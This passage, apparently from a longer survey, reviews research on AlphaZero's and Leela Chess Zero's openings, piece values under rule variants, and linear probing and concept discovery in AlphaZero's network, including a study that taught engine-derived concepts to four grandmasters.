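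| First moves of | Entropy in bits | Effective number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero, run 1, after a million steps | 2.76 | 6.8 |
| AlphaZero, run 2 | 2.81 | 7.0 |
| AlphaZero, run 3 | 3.02 | 8.1 |
| People, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top players, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

The early human figure is about what we would get if 94% of games began with 1. e4 and the rest with one other move. By the early twentieth century, 1. d4 had become slightly more popular than 1. e4, and 1. c4 and 1. Nf3 spread later. AlphaZero adopted 1. e4 and 1. d4 in the same short period.

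Human players started with one first move and added others, while AlphaZero started with all twenty and discarded most of them. Much of this difference comes from the starting points. The entropy of first-move choices was near zero in early human play, so it had little room to fall, while a network with random weights begins close to the maximum of 4.32 bits, so its entropy has little room to rise. The direction of change is therefore weak evidence about how either one learns.

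The final figures aren't directly comparable either, because the noise added during training inflates AlphaZero's. This noise made up a quarter of the prior at the root of each search, and the network learned to reproduce the stray visits it caused. A program that chooses equally among four first moves has an entropy of 2 bits. If noise shifts 10% of the weight evenly onto the other sixteen moves, the entropy rises to 2.67 bits and the effective number of moves rises from 4 to 6.4. A small amount of noise could therefore explain most of the gap between AlphaZero's 7 or 8 effective moves and the 3.7 of top players.

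The human data are also limited, because only 135 games survive from before 1800 and the modern figure pools many players, each of whom may have a narrower repertoire than the group. Still, we can safely conclude that both AlphaZero and human players came to concentrate mostly on a minority of the twenty possible first moves, with 1. e4 and 1. d4 prominent among them.

### Two replies to the Ruy Lopez

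Black's traditional answer to the Ruy Lopez is 3...a6, which forces White's bishop to capture the knight or move. The Berlin Defence, 3...Nf6, attacks White's pawn on e4 instead. McGrath and colleagues compared the priors of four complete training runs, each with different random starting weights.

| Run | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 3...Bc5 | All other replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 4.6% |
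| 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% | 5.2% |

Against the Ruy Lopez, two of the four training runs preferred 3...a6 and the other two preferred the Berlin (3...Nf6), each by a wide margin. In all four, these two replies together get about 94% of the weight, while 3...Bc5, which people also play, gets almost none. The random seed seems to have affected only which of the two main replies a run preferred.

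McGrath and colleagues were not surprised, because they see no major theoretical difference between the moves. If both moves keep the game drawn, neither pair of runs made a mistake. This is an expert judgement, not a proof, although the experts include co-author Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007. It could be tested by making each run play the move the other pair chose more often and checking whether its results get worse.

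If the moves are equally good, the training loop probably explains why each run prefers one so heavily. Early on, evaluations are unreliable, and one move will look slightly better by chance. The search visits it more often, and training on those visits raises its prior, which attracts still more visits in the next search. Game results would eventually correct this preference if the favoured move were worse, but not if the two are equal, so a small chance difference can grow into a 90% preference.

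Human players strongly preferred 3...a6, and their preference lasted much longer. They knew the Berlin in the nineteenth century but thought it slightly worse for Black. Opinion changed after Kramnik used it successfully in his world championship match against Garry Kasparov in 2000. The main dispute was about the Berlin endgame, where the players exchange queens early and Black loses the right to castle by recapturing with the king. Kramnik told Tomašev and colleagues that engines of the 1990s put White ahead by about one pawn there. He thought they exaggerated Black's problems, namely the lost castling rights and the difficulty of connecting the rooks. He says that modern engines rate most of these positions as equal.

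In the runs that chose the Berlin, AlphaZero came to prefer it soon after learning the basics, whereas human players had doubted it for a century. DeepMind's 2017 version also played it in both of the published games in which it had Black. These results support Kramnik against the older verdict, but somewhat indirectly, because the most probable line in Tomašev and colleagues' network after 1. e4 avoids the disputed endgame. White castles, lets Black's knight take the pawn on e4 and attacks that knight with 5. Re1. Each side soon loses its king's pawn and a knight, but the queens stay on the board, Black castles too and the position becomes nearly symmetrical. Players already knew this line as a way for Black to equalise. A program can therefore favour 3...Nf6, as Kramnik did, without evaluating the endgame that made the move controversial.

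### Openings for chess with different rules

AlphaZero needs only the rules of a game to learn it, so DeepMind could train it on chess variants that have no developed opening theory. Tomašev and colleagues made nine small changes to the rules of chess, one at a time, and trained a new network from scratch for each, again for a million steps. They then collected 10,000 games of each variant at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move.

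The clearest example is chess without castling, where AlphaZero rediscovered human theory up to about the point where castling comes in, then replaced the castling moves. Tomašev and colleagues give AlphaZero's predicted line after 1. d4. Black challenges White's centre with 3...c5, and on move 7 White puts a bishop on g2, reaching a standard position in the Tarrasch Defence. In ordinary chess White is about to castle. Here, after 7...h6, White's king moves to f1 and later to g2. The predicted line after 1. e4 follows a well-known branch of the Sicilian for eleven moves by each side, and Black's king moves to g7 not long afterwards.

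The Berlin line above, Black's best-known way of neutralising 1. e4, can't happen in no-castling chess, since both sides castle in it. Without it, AlphaZero has no comparably strong preference among the replies to 1. e4. Tomašev and colleagues measured the entropy of AlphaZero's prior over the next 20 plies (a ply is a move by one side). By this measure, the effective number of continuations after 1. e4 rose, as we would expect, from about 20 billion in ordinary chess to 810 billion without castling. After 1. Nf3 it fell from about 6.8 trillion to 2.2 trillion.

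Some of the other changes also have effects that make sense:

- If pawns can only ever move one square, 1. e4 and 1. d4 are illegal. AlphaZero put 60% of its weight on 1. d3, 1. e3, 1. c3 and 1. h3, which together get 13% in ordinary chess.
- In "Torpedo" chess, pawns can move two squares from anywhere. The weight on 1. d4 rose from 38% to 66%.
- If pawns can also step backwards, AlphaZero strongly prefers the French Defence as Black. One possible reason is that the French normally shuts in a bishop behind the pawn on e6, and here the pawn can go back to e7 and let it out.
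- If castling is illegal only for the first ten moves, AlphaZero's preferred lines keep the position closed and castle later.

Tomašev and colleagues also started games from four openings that human theory considers playable but not quite the best. One is the King's Gambit (1. e4 e5 2. f4), in which White offers a pawn on the second move. AlphaZero's games substantially favoured Black under ordinary rules and under every changed rule set where the opening was possible, although most of the longer games were drawn. Another, the Chigorin Defence (1. d4 d5 2. c4 Nc6), appears to lose for Black if pawns can move sideways. White won every game in a small sample played at one minute per move. The researchers call this result preliminary, and wins in games between copies of one program don't prove that the opening loses.

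### Piece values without a tradition

Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. To find the equivalent for each rule set, Tomašev and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the 10,000 fast games. It predicts the result of a game from the difference in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens alone:

$$g_w(s) = \tanh(w^{\top} d)$$

Here $d$ lists those differences (plus a constant), $w$ holds one weight for each, and the tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and +1. Dividing every weight by the pawn's weight gives the piece values in pawns.

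| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Pawns move one square only | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 |
| Pawns can step back | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The first row is close to the human values, which suggests that the method works. In the last row, every piece is worth 37% to 47% less in pawns. These pieces move exactly as before, so the pawn, which can now move sideways, has probably become more valuable. AlphaZero often exchanges a knight or bishop for two pawns under these rules, which fits this interpretation. The numbers are averages over one program's fast games, and Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating them as a gold standard.

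### Rules or habit

AlphaZero developed definite openings under each of these sets of rules without any games to imitate. When a rule changed, the openings that depended on it changed, but in the no-castling lines much of the rest stayed the same. This is good evidence that rules and self-play are enough to produce an opening theory, and that much of what human theory recommends for ordinary chess follows from the rules.

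Some differences between networks come from the random seed rather than the rules. Tomašev and colleagues took 20-ply openings from the ordinary network and measured how probable they were under networks trained with other rules. A typical opening was about 13 times less probable when stalemate counted as a win instead of a draw, and about 33 billion times less probable when pawns could move sideways. The Ruy Lopez table gives an idea of how much two networks for ordinary chess can differ. By the same measure, runs 1 and 2 differ by a factor of about 25 on Black's third move alone, though only in games that get that far. The effect of the stalemate rule could therefore be partly or wholly due to the seed, but the effect of sideways pawns is far too large for that.

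The new openings are also hard to judge. Tomašev and colleagues had no outside opponent to test the networks against, so they assumed the networks were about as strong as the one for ordinary chess and relied on Kramnik to assess the games. He had made one prediction beforehand, that White's advantage would grow somewhat without castling. White's score did rise, from 51.8% to 53.3% in the fast games and from 50.8% to 51.3% in the slow ones.

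In January 2020, professionals played a no-castling tournament in Chennai, and one game began 1. d4 d5 2. c4 c6 3. Nc3 Nf6 4. Nf3. The last move is very natural in ordinary chess, but AlphaZero rates it as imprecise here because White may want to put a pawn on f3 and shelter the king behind it. White played the move out of habit, although part of the reason for it no longer applied without castling.

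With more practice, players might drop such moves and arrive at AlphaZero's openings by themselves. That would be a much stronger test of whether the rules lead different learners to the same theory, but only if the players hadn't seen the engine's openings. Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's games when he answered 1. f4 with 1...h5 in a no-castling game against Boris Gelfand.

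## Human and new chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network

AlphaZero's openings show what it plays but not how it judges a position. When it castles, its network might be computing something like king safety, or something no chess player would recognise. McGrath and colleagues tried to find out by examining the numbers the network computes between receiving a position and producing a move and an evaluation.

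Researchers had found recognisable features inside networks that label photographs or process language. Those networks trained on human-made data, often with human-chosen labels, so the human concepts could have come from the data. AlphaZero trained only on games against itself, so any human chess concept in its network must come from the game itself or from the way DeepMind built and trained the program.

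### How a linear probe works

The main part of AlphaZero's network is a chain of 20 blocks. Each block passes 16,384 numbers to the next, 256 for each square of the board. These numbers, called activations, change with the position, but the designers did not assign them meanings.

Searching AlphaZero's network for a concept requires a way to compute the concept exactly, so McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function from positions to numbers. They took 93 of these functions from Stockfish 8's evaluation code. These include scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats and space, most of them in separate versions for each side and each phase of the game, and the total evaluation that combines them. The researchers wrote 116 more for specific features, such as whether a knight attacks two pieces of higher value at once.

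A linear probe tries to reproduce the concept as a weighted sum of the activations. If $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of activations after some block, the probe computes

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b$$

and the researchers choose the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ to make

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(g(\mathbf{z}_n) - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1$$

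as small as possible, where $c_n$ is the true value of the concept in position $n$. The second term adds up the sizes of all the weights and charges for them, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The probe is therefore sparse, meaning that it reads only a small part of the activations. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts the sum into a probability.

The probe should be this simple because the activations still carry information about where the pieces stand. A powerful probe could work out king safety from that information by itself, so its success would not be evidence that AlphaZero computes it. A sparse weighted sum can compute very little, so if it succeeds, the network has probably done most of the computation already.

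The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept, each block and each saved stage of AlphaZero's training, without changing the network. For most concepts they used 100,000 positions from human games in the ChessBase database, then tested the probe on 30,000 others. They scored it by

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - g(\mathbf{z}_m))^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the concept's average over the test positions. Suppose a concept has the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 in four positions, and the probe gives 0.5, 1, 2 and 2.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5, against 5 for someone who always answers with the average, 1.5, so $r^2$ is 0.9. A perfect probe scores 1, and always answering with the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers balanced the two answers and rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0.

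### Ruling out easy explanations

A probe could score highly even if AlphaZero had learned nothing, because some concepts are easy to compute from the board position. For example, a probe can tell whether White has a queen by adding up the 64 inputs that mark where White's queen might be. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the raw input, before the network's first block.

McGrath and colleagues also ran the probes on a network with random weights. Even an untrained network turns the position into a much longer list of numbers, which gives a probe more to choose from. In another test, they replaced a concept with random numbers unrelated to the position. The later journal version reports that probes for these numbers scored zero at every block and every stage, so the method does not find patterns in random data.

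The network computes everything from the input, so it can't add information about a position, only make that information easier to use. An encrypted photograph contains as much information as the original, but nobody can see what is in it. When $r^2$ rises from the input to block 10, or from the start of training to the end, the network has put the concept into a form that can be calculated with a simple sum.

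### Readable concepts

Early in training, probes of AlphaZero's network could barely predict Stockfish 8's total score. They began to improve substantially after 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps on they reached an $r^2$ above 0.75 by the tenth block. Their accuracy levelled off at about 128,000 steps.

Many other concepts developed similarly. They were hard to read from the raw input or the untrained network, and remained so until about 32,000 training steps, around when the standard openings appeared. After that, accuracy rose quickly over the early blocks and typically stopped rising at about the tenth. The remaining blocks may be selecting moves or computing things that were not on the researchers' list.

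The result for the total score is less surprising than it looks, because Stockfish's programmers chose its terms to help predict who will win, and AlphaZero's value network is trained to predict the same thing. Two good predictors of the same outcome will largely agree, even if they work differently. A high $r^2$ here is therefore mainly evidence of what the opening section calls agreement on values. The narrower concepts provide better evidence of agreement on concepts.

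One of these concepts is the mate threat, where the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. Recognising one requires a player to consider the opponent's moves and their consequences. The probe's accuracy for mate threats rose from block to block through the trained network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, before the tree search begins. Nobody trained it to recognise mate threats, but a network that overlooked them would often predict the wrong winner. Because the rules define checkmate, any strong player needs something like this concept, whether or not they have studied human chess theory.

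Concepts that involve human judgement gave a more mixed result. Stockfish's threat score, for example, uses values that programmers chose for each kind of threat. In the well-trained network, a linear probe could predict this score best from an early block and much less accurately from later ones. The probe's accuracy improved at first but fell late in training, while AlphaZero was still getting stronger. AlphaZero may have come to weigh threats differently from Stockfish, or it may have continued to use the same information in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Stockfish's material score, which adjusts the value of the pieces to the position, also became harder to predict from the later blocks after about 100,000 training steps.

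McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for the total score made its largest errors. In twelve of these, the probe's prediction was far more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all twelve White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's score doesn't need to account for this, because its search follows a series of captures to the end before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange of queens, so its network has to account for the coming capture. The two programs divide the work between search and evaluation differently, so these errors don't necessarily reflect different assessments of the chess.

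The researchers repeated the probing on a second complete training run, which began from different random weights. The same concepts emerged at similar times and places in the network. The four runs were less consistent in their replies to the Ruy Lopez, where the seed seemed to decide between two moves. However, the shared method could explain the similarity in concepts, as with AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero.

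### From piece values to king safety

A probe can detect a concept in AlphaZero's network even if that concept has no influence on the network's evaluation. To relate concepts to evaluation, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the network's value output $v$ from human concepts alone. They used the same kind of tanh formula that Tomašev and colleagues had fitted to finished games, but fitted it to the network's own predictions. Refitting it at each stage of training showed how the formula's weights changed.

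They started with the same differences in piece counts, using only positions where at least one count differed. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the values that beginners learn. The network had reached them from its own games alone, without the centuries of play that people drew on. This is one of the clearest agreements between the network and human players, because the values are numbers and nothing in the network's design favours five pawns for a rook over four or six. The fitted weights are averages over many positions, like the textbook values, and don't show that the network adds up pieces the way a beginner does.

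The researchers then used six of Stockfish's broader scores, scaled to make their weights comparable. Material became important first, at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important from about 32,000 steps, and space followed late in training with a fairly small weight. The sixth score, imbalance, which rewards particular combinations of pieces such as a pair of bishops, contributed almost nothing.

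Human beginners also learn about material first. This order makes sense in self-play. An extra queen helps even a weak player, so its value soon shows up in the results of early games. An exposed king is a disadvantage only against an opponent who knows how to attack it, and in self-play that opponent has to learn at the same time.

### Kramnik's assessment

Vladimir Kramnik approached the same question by studying games that AlphaZero played against earlier versions of itself. The researchers gave him 100 randomly chosen games from each of three pairings. He described the differences between versions before seeing the team's other quantitative results, so that they could not influence him.

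- **16,000 against 32,000 steps:** the earlier version had only a crude idea of what pieces are worth. It misjudged complicated exchanges and lost games because it ended up with too little material, while the later version had a solid grasp of material.
- **32,000 against 64,000 steps:** the main difference was king safety. The earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks, including those that involved giving up material for a long-term advantage, and overestimated its own.
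- **64,000 against 128,000 steps:** the later version was much better at telling which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted the material its opponent offered, defended well and won with the extra pieces. He saw less difference in quiet positions and endgames.

Kramnik's assessment agrees well with the fitted weights, with material first and king safety later. The agreement is informative because he was looking at moves, while the weights came from the network's evaluations of other positions. But he was a single expert and a co-author of the paper, and many chess players would have guessed the same order.

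Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics, meaning short forcing sequences, before it learned positional play, where a plan may take many moves to work. To test this, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, all considered equal in opening theory. Each pair of versions played 1,000 games with each set of openings, and each version played both sides. The last column gives the later version's advantage in Elo, the chess rating scale, on which a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64%.

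| Versions | Openings | Later version won | Drawn | Later version lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 and 64,000 steps | sharp | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 32,000 and 64,000 steps | quiet | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 64,000 and 128,000 steps | sharp | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 64,000 and 128,000 steps | quiet | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The gains were slightly larger in the sharp openings in both pairings. McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence, but it may be weaker than that, because quiet openings produce more draws, which bring the score closer to 50% and make the same improvement look smaller. If tactics come first, the second pairing should also have shown positional play catching up, but it didn't.

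The researchers offer a plausible mechanism. Early in training, the prior spreads its weight over many moves, so the search uses its 800 simulations on short lines. As the prior concentrates on fewer moves, the same number of simulations reaches further ahead, and the search can begin to evaluate the positions that slow plans lead to.

### What the probes could miss or misread

The probes never predicted some human concepts well. One was the number of a player's own pawns on the same colour of square as their only bishop, which matters to chess players because those pawns get in the bishop's way. Even at their best, the probes did poorly on this count. For a few other concepts, accuracy stayed near zero at every block and every stage. Pawn concepts were over-represented among the failures.

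AlphaZero may still use these features even though the probes for them failed. There are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece, so a probe needs many weights to cover them, and the sparsity penalty discourages using many weights. The simplest measure of material shows how strong this effect can be. The difference between the two sides' piece values is an exact weighted sum of the network's input, with nine added for each of one's own queens, nine subtracted for each enemy queen, and so on for the other pieces. A linear probe without a penalty could read it perfectly from the raw input, but the sparse probe could do so only from the trained network. A failed probe is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one.

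A successful probe can also mislead. If the network computes something correlated with king safety, such as the number of enemy pieces near the king, the probe may be detecting that instead. Testing on new positions doesn't help if the two are correlated there as well. There is also no particular $r^2$ at which a concept counts as present.

To show that AlphaZero uses a concept, researchers would have to change the concept and observe the effect on its play. But it is hard to change only one thing on a chessboard. Moving a piece so that it no longer threatens the queen also changes its mobility, the squares it defends and perhaps the safety of a king. Researchers could alter the network's activations instead, but this might put the network into a state that no real position produces. McGrath and colleagues describe both problems and claim only a correlation.

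The choice of concepts also limits the result. All of them came from a human-built engine or from the researchers themselves, and the test positions came from human games. A different version of Stockfish would have supplied different formulas, and no grandmaster judges positions exactly as Stockfish 8 does. The study can show that many of these human-chosen concepts are readable in AlphaZero's network, but not how much of what the network has learned they cover.

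In a first attempt to look beyond the list, the researchers used a standard technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, to break up each block's activations into 36 recurring patterns without specifying any concepts beforehand. Some patterns were easy to interpret. One in the third block counts how many enemy pieces can move to each square, which would help in working out exchanges. Most patterns in the later blocks had no explanation. They could contain ideas that people lack, or the technique could have divided the activations unhelpfully.

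### Searching for concepts that people lack

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero's own play, tried to discard those people already had, and tested whether grandmasters could learn the rest.

They first looked for evidence that there was anything to find. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, passed them through AlphaZero's network, and computed the rank of the activations for each group. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. Two activations that always rise and fall together, for example, count as one direction.

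| Part of the network | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Largest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Last layer before the policy and value parts divide | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| First layer of the policy part | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have a rank about 5% higher in the last shared layer and 3% higher in the policy layer. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) consider whether this is simply because AlphaZero's games contain more varied positions. If so, their rank should also be higher at the input, but it is slightly lower there.

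Another explanation is possible. The network learned from AlphaZero's games, so training pushed it to draw fine distinctions between the positions that arise in them, but not between positions that only people reach. Its activations could therefore vary more on familiar positions even if a grandmaster would find nothing new there. Schut and colleagues call the rank only an informal proxy for the number of concepts.

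### Extracting and filtering the new concepts

The method assumes that AlphaZero prefers one plan over another because of some concept, and that this concept corresponds to a direction in the activations. Schut and colleagues had AlphaZero play 1,308 games and kept 3,974 positions in which the final network and a version 75 Elo points weaker chose different moves. The final network's choices in these positions probably depend on something AlphaZero learned late in training.

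In each position, the tree search produces a favoured line of play and several inferior ones. Let $\mathbf{z}^+_t$ be the activations $t$ moves into the favoured line and $\mathbf{z}^-_t$ those at the same depth in an inferior line. The researchers then look for a list of weights $\mathbf{v}$, the concept vector, by solving

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^+_t \ge \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^-_t \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

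In other words, the concept should be at least as strong throughout the good line as in the bad one, and the vector should have few non-zero weights. (A vector of zeros would solve the problem as printed, so the actual computation must exclude it somehow.) If the plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. Adding inferior lines that branch off later makes an accidental fit less likely.

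Schut and colleagues checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. For vectors from the last shared layer, the inequality held in 99% of new examples for the presence of a particular piece, 92% for strategic themes such as open files, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. A random vector would satisfy it in about half.

They also tested whether the vectors affect play, which the earlier probes could not show. When they added a small amount of a theme's vector to the network's activations, it chose the right move more often in puzzles on that theme, and the best-fitting vectors helped most. This is good evidence that the network uses vectors like these, but the test covered only known human themes, not the new concepts.

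The researchers filtered the vectors from AlphaZero's games twice, because most were useless for teaching. Many applied to only one position or represented something familiar.

The researchers tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each concept, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the favoured plan fits the concept vector. As the student, they chose the latest version that agreed with the final network on fewer than 20% of the best moves in these positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes, tested it on others, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

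The novelty test rebuilt each concept vector in two ways, once from the main directions of variation in human games and once from those in AlphaZero's games. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions gave the better reconstruction at every number of directions the researchers tried. The test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates after both filters.

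An idea counts as novel here if it is a poor match for positions from human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. Grandmasters may already know such an idea but seldom get to play it, or consider it too risky, so their reactions are a useful check on the filter.

### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

In one of the puzzles, White must choose a ninth move and has not yet developed the bishop on c1. Black has knights on d4 and f6, a bishop on g7 and an unmoved pawn on h7. A pawn on e5 protects the d4 knight. The grandmaster who received this puzzle chose 9. Be3, which puts the bishop on a natural square.

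AlphaZero plays 9. Bg5. If Black attacks the bishop with 9...h6, the bishop retreats to e3. White has then in effect given Black a free move, because the position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

A free move is normally a gift, but this one weakens the squares around Black's king. The pawn on h6 also gives White something to attack by advancing the g-pawn. The difference shows most clearly in one of the lines that Schut and colleagues analysed:

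1. Black castles, bringing the king behind the weakened pawns.
2. White captures the knight on d4, Black's e-pawn recaptures, and White's queen takes that pawn.
3. Black's knight jumps from f6 to g4, which opens the diagonal from the bishop on g7 to White's queen.
4. White leaves the queen where it is and takes the knight with a pawn.
5. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop on e3 recaptures on d4.

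White has given up a queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, or nine points for seven by the textbook values. According to Schut and colleagues, White is nevertheless better, because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. The same sacrifice loses with the pawn on h7. These are engine evaluations of a complicated position, not proofs, but they explain why AlphaZero uses a move to provoke the pawn's advance.

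After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and agreed that the pawn on h6 was a target. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players already use bishops to provoke pawn weaknesses. They think the connection with a queen sacrifice that brings no immediate gain may be new. If so, the new concept combines familiar ones where a person would not think to combine them.

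The concept is also hard to name. In another puzzle for the same concept vector, White makes a quiet queen move and later pushes a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, along with some tactics. That description would fit many good chess moves. They also tried to characterize the concepts by linking them statistically to known ones, but the resulting network contained 29% of all possible connections. With so many links, a connection to "space", for instance, does little to show what makes a concept distinctive.

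### Teaching four grandmasters

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. One was rated between 2600 and 2700 and the others between 2700 and 2800, which puts them among the strongest players in the world. Kramnik had already worked with DeepMind on AlphaZero for years. The published scores are anonymous.

Each player received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts and had two hours to solve them at home. They then spent an hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's analysis but no explanation in words. Finally, they had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave the wrong reasons for it.

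The percentages below are those of the 2023 preprint. The numbers of puzzles in brackets are the ones that fit them.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Improvement in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 42 |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) | 25 |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 16 |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) | 6 |

All four players improved, together going from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Five of the 11 additional correct answers came from the player who started at zero, and the fourth player solved just one more puzzle than before. If the lesson had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still improve in one case out of sixteen.

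A bigger problem than chance is that the preprint describes no control group, so we can't separate learning the concepts from other effects of taking the test. By the second round, the players had seen a dozen or more of AlphaZero's solutions. They could have learned that the answer is often a quiet move, or one that ignores material, without learning any particular concept. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. Schut and colleagues say that difficulty could vary, and they don't mention swapping the two sets for some players to balance it out.

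Schut and colleagues had used this kind of comparison for the student networks, some of which trained on random positions. The equivalent for people would be to show some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then give everyone the same final test. Even this would have left a lot of uncertainty, because there were only four players and they received different concepts. The preprint says that the results "show" an improvement, which the journal version changes to the slightly more careful "suggest".

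The scoring is also a problem because it treats AlphaZero's move as the only right answer. In one puzzle Black has a drawn endgame, and AlphaZero offers a pawn exchange that forces the draw at once. A grandmaster objected that many other moves also draw, without any risk, and leave White a chance to go wrong. By the definition in the opening section, every move that keeps the draw is sound. A player who chose one of the others would have lost the point, even though the move was equally sound and gave better practical chances.

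The individual answers show that some players did learn something. The player who missed the bishop move had failed all four of the first puzzles for that concept, but solved two of the four new ones. In one of these, the player found AlphaZero's plan of attacking a pawn to tie a black rook to its defence before starting play on the other side of the board. On another concept, playing for space when behind in material, a player found AlphaZero's move in the first round but rejected it in the second, apparently because Black could keep the extra pawn. Several players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

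It is unclear from the players' comments whether the ideas were new to them. One grandmaster described a bishop manoeuvre as "something new", and another plan was "not natural". But one player who had wanted to sacrifice a bishop judged AlphaZero's quiet solution to the position technically strong and still "within [the] human perspective".

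## Leela Chess Zero checked against exact endgames and against itself

Schut and colleagues had to count AlphaZero's move as the right answer in their puzzles because nobody knows the true value of most chess positions. But people have computed exact values for endgames with few pieces, so an engine's moves there can be right or wrong. Outside researchers have used these values to test Leela Chess Zero, the volunteer-built version of AlphaZero that anyone can download.

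### What Leela copied and what it changed

Leela uses AlphaZero's training loop. According to the project's own account, cited in *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022), Leela overtook AlphaZero's published strength in 2020.

The volunteers also changed what the network predicts. AlphaZero's value network returns a single number, so a dead draw and a position that either side may win can both score 0. Leela's returns separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Another output predicts how many moves remain, which lets the search prefer shorter wins. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that Leela also differs from AlphaZero in training games by ending each search when additional visits would barely change the search probabilities.

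The largest change is to the network itself. AlphaZero's was convolutional, like the networks that had trouble with ladders in Go. Chess pieces also act over long distances, and *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) argues for replacing convolution with a transformer, in which every square can draw on every other square in a single layer. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe the version that Leela adopted. How strongly square $i$ draws on square $j$ depends on

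$$\frac{\mathbf{q}_i^{\top}\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{ij}(s)$$

where $\mathbf{q}_i$ and $\mathbf{k}_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the network computes for the two squares. The second term is a correction that it computes from the whole position $s$. In one example, with a white rook on c1, the first term is large for important pieces and the second for squares a rook's move away. Their sum picks out a pinned black knight on c5.

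Monroe and colleagues ran 2,000 games between Leela with a transformer and Leela with a convolutional network of about the same size. The transformer added more than 100 Elo points at each of three time limits.

None of these Leela networks trained on human games. Haque and colleagues describe T networks, which learn by self-play, and J networks, which are stronger and learn from recorded games of the T networks. The transformer in the 2,000-game match trained on games from an April 2024 self-play run. Monroe and colleagues instead trained the same kind of network on human blitz games to make Maia-3, which correctly predicts a person's move 57.1% of the time. Leela's independence from human players therefore comes from its training data, not its network design.

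The main studies of Leela can't show whether it also settled on AlphaZero's openings, whether it prefers the Berlin to 3...a6, or how closely its openings match human practice before 2017. Haque and colleagues used positions with at most four pieces, Monroe and colleagues measured playing strength, and Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, mostly used positions from after move 15. These studies do show how reliable Leela's judgement is, which affects how much weight its choice of openings would deserve. The project publishes its training data, so anyone could count Leela's openings as Silver and colleagues counted AlphaZero's.

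### Exact answers for small endgames

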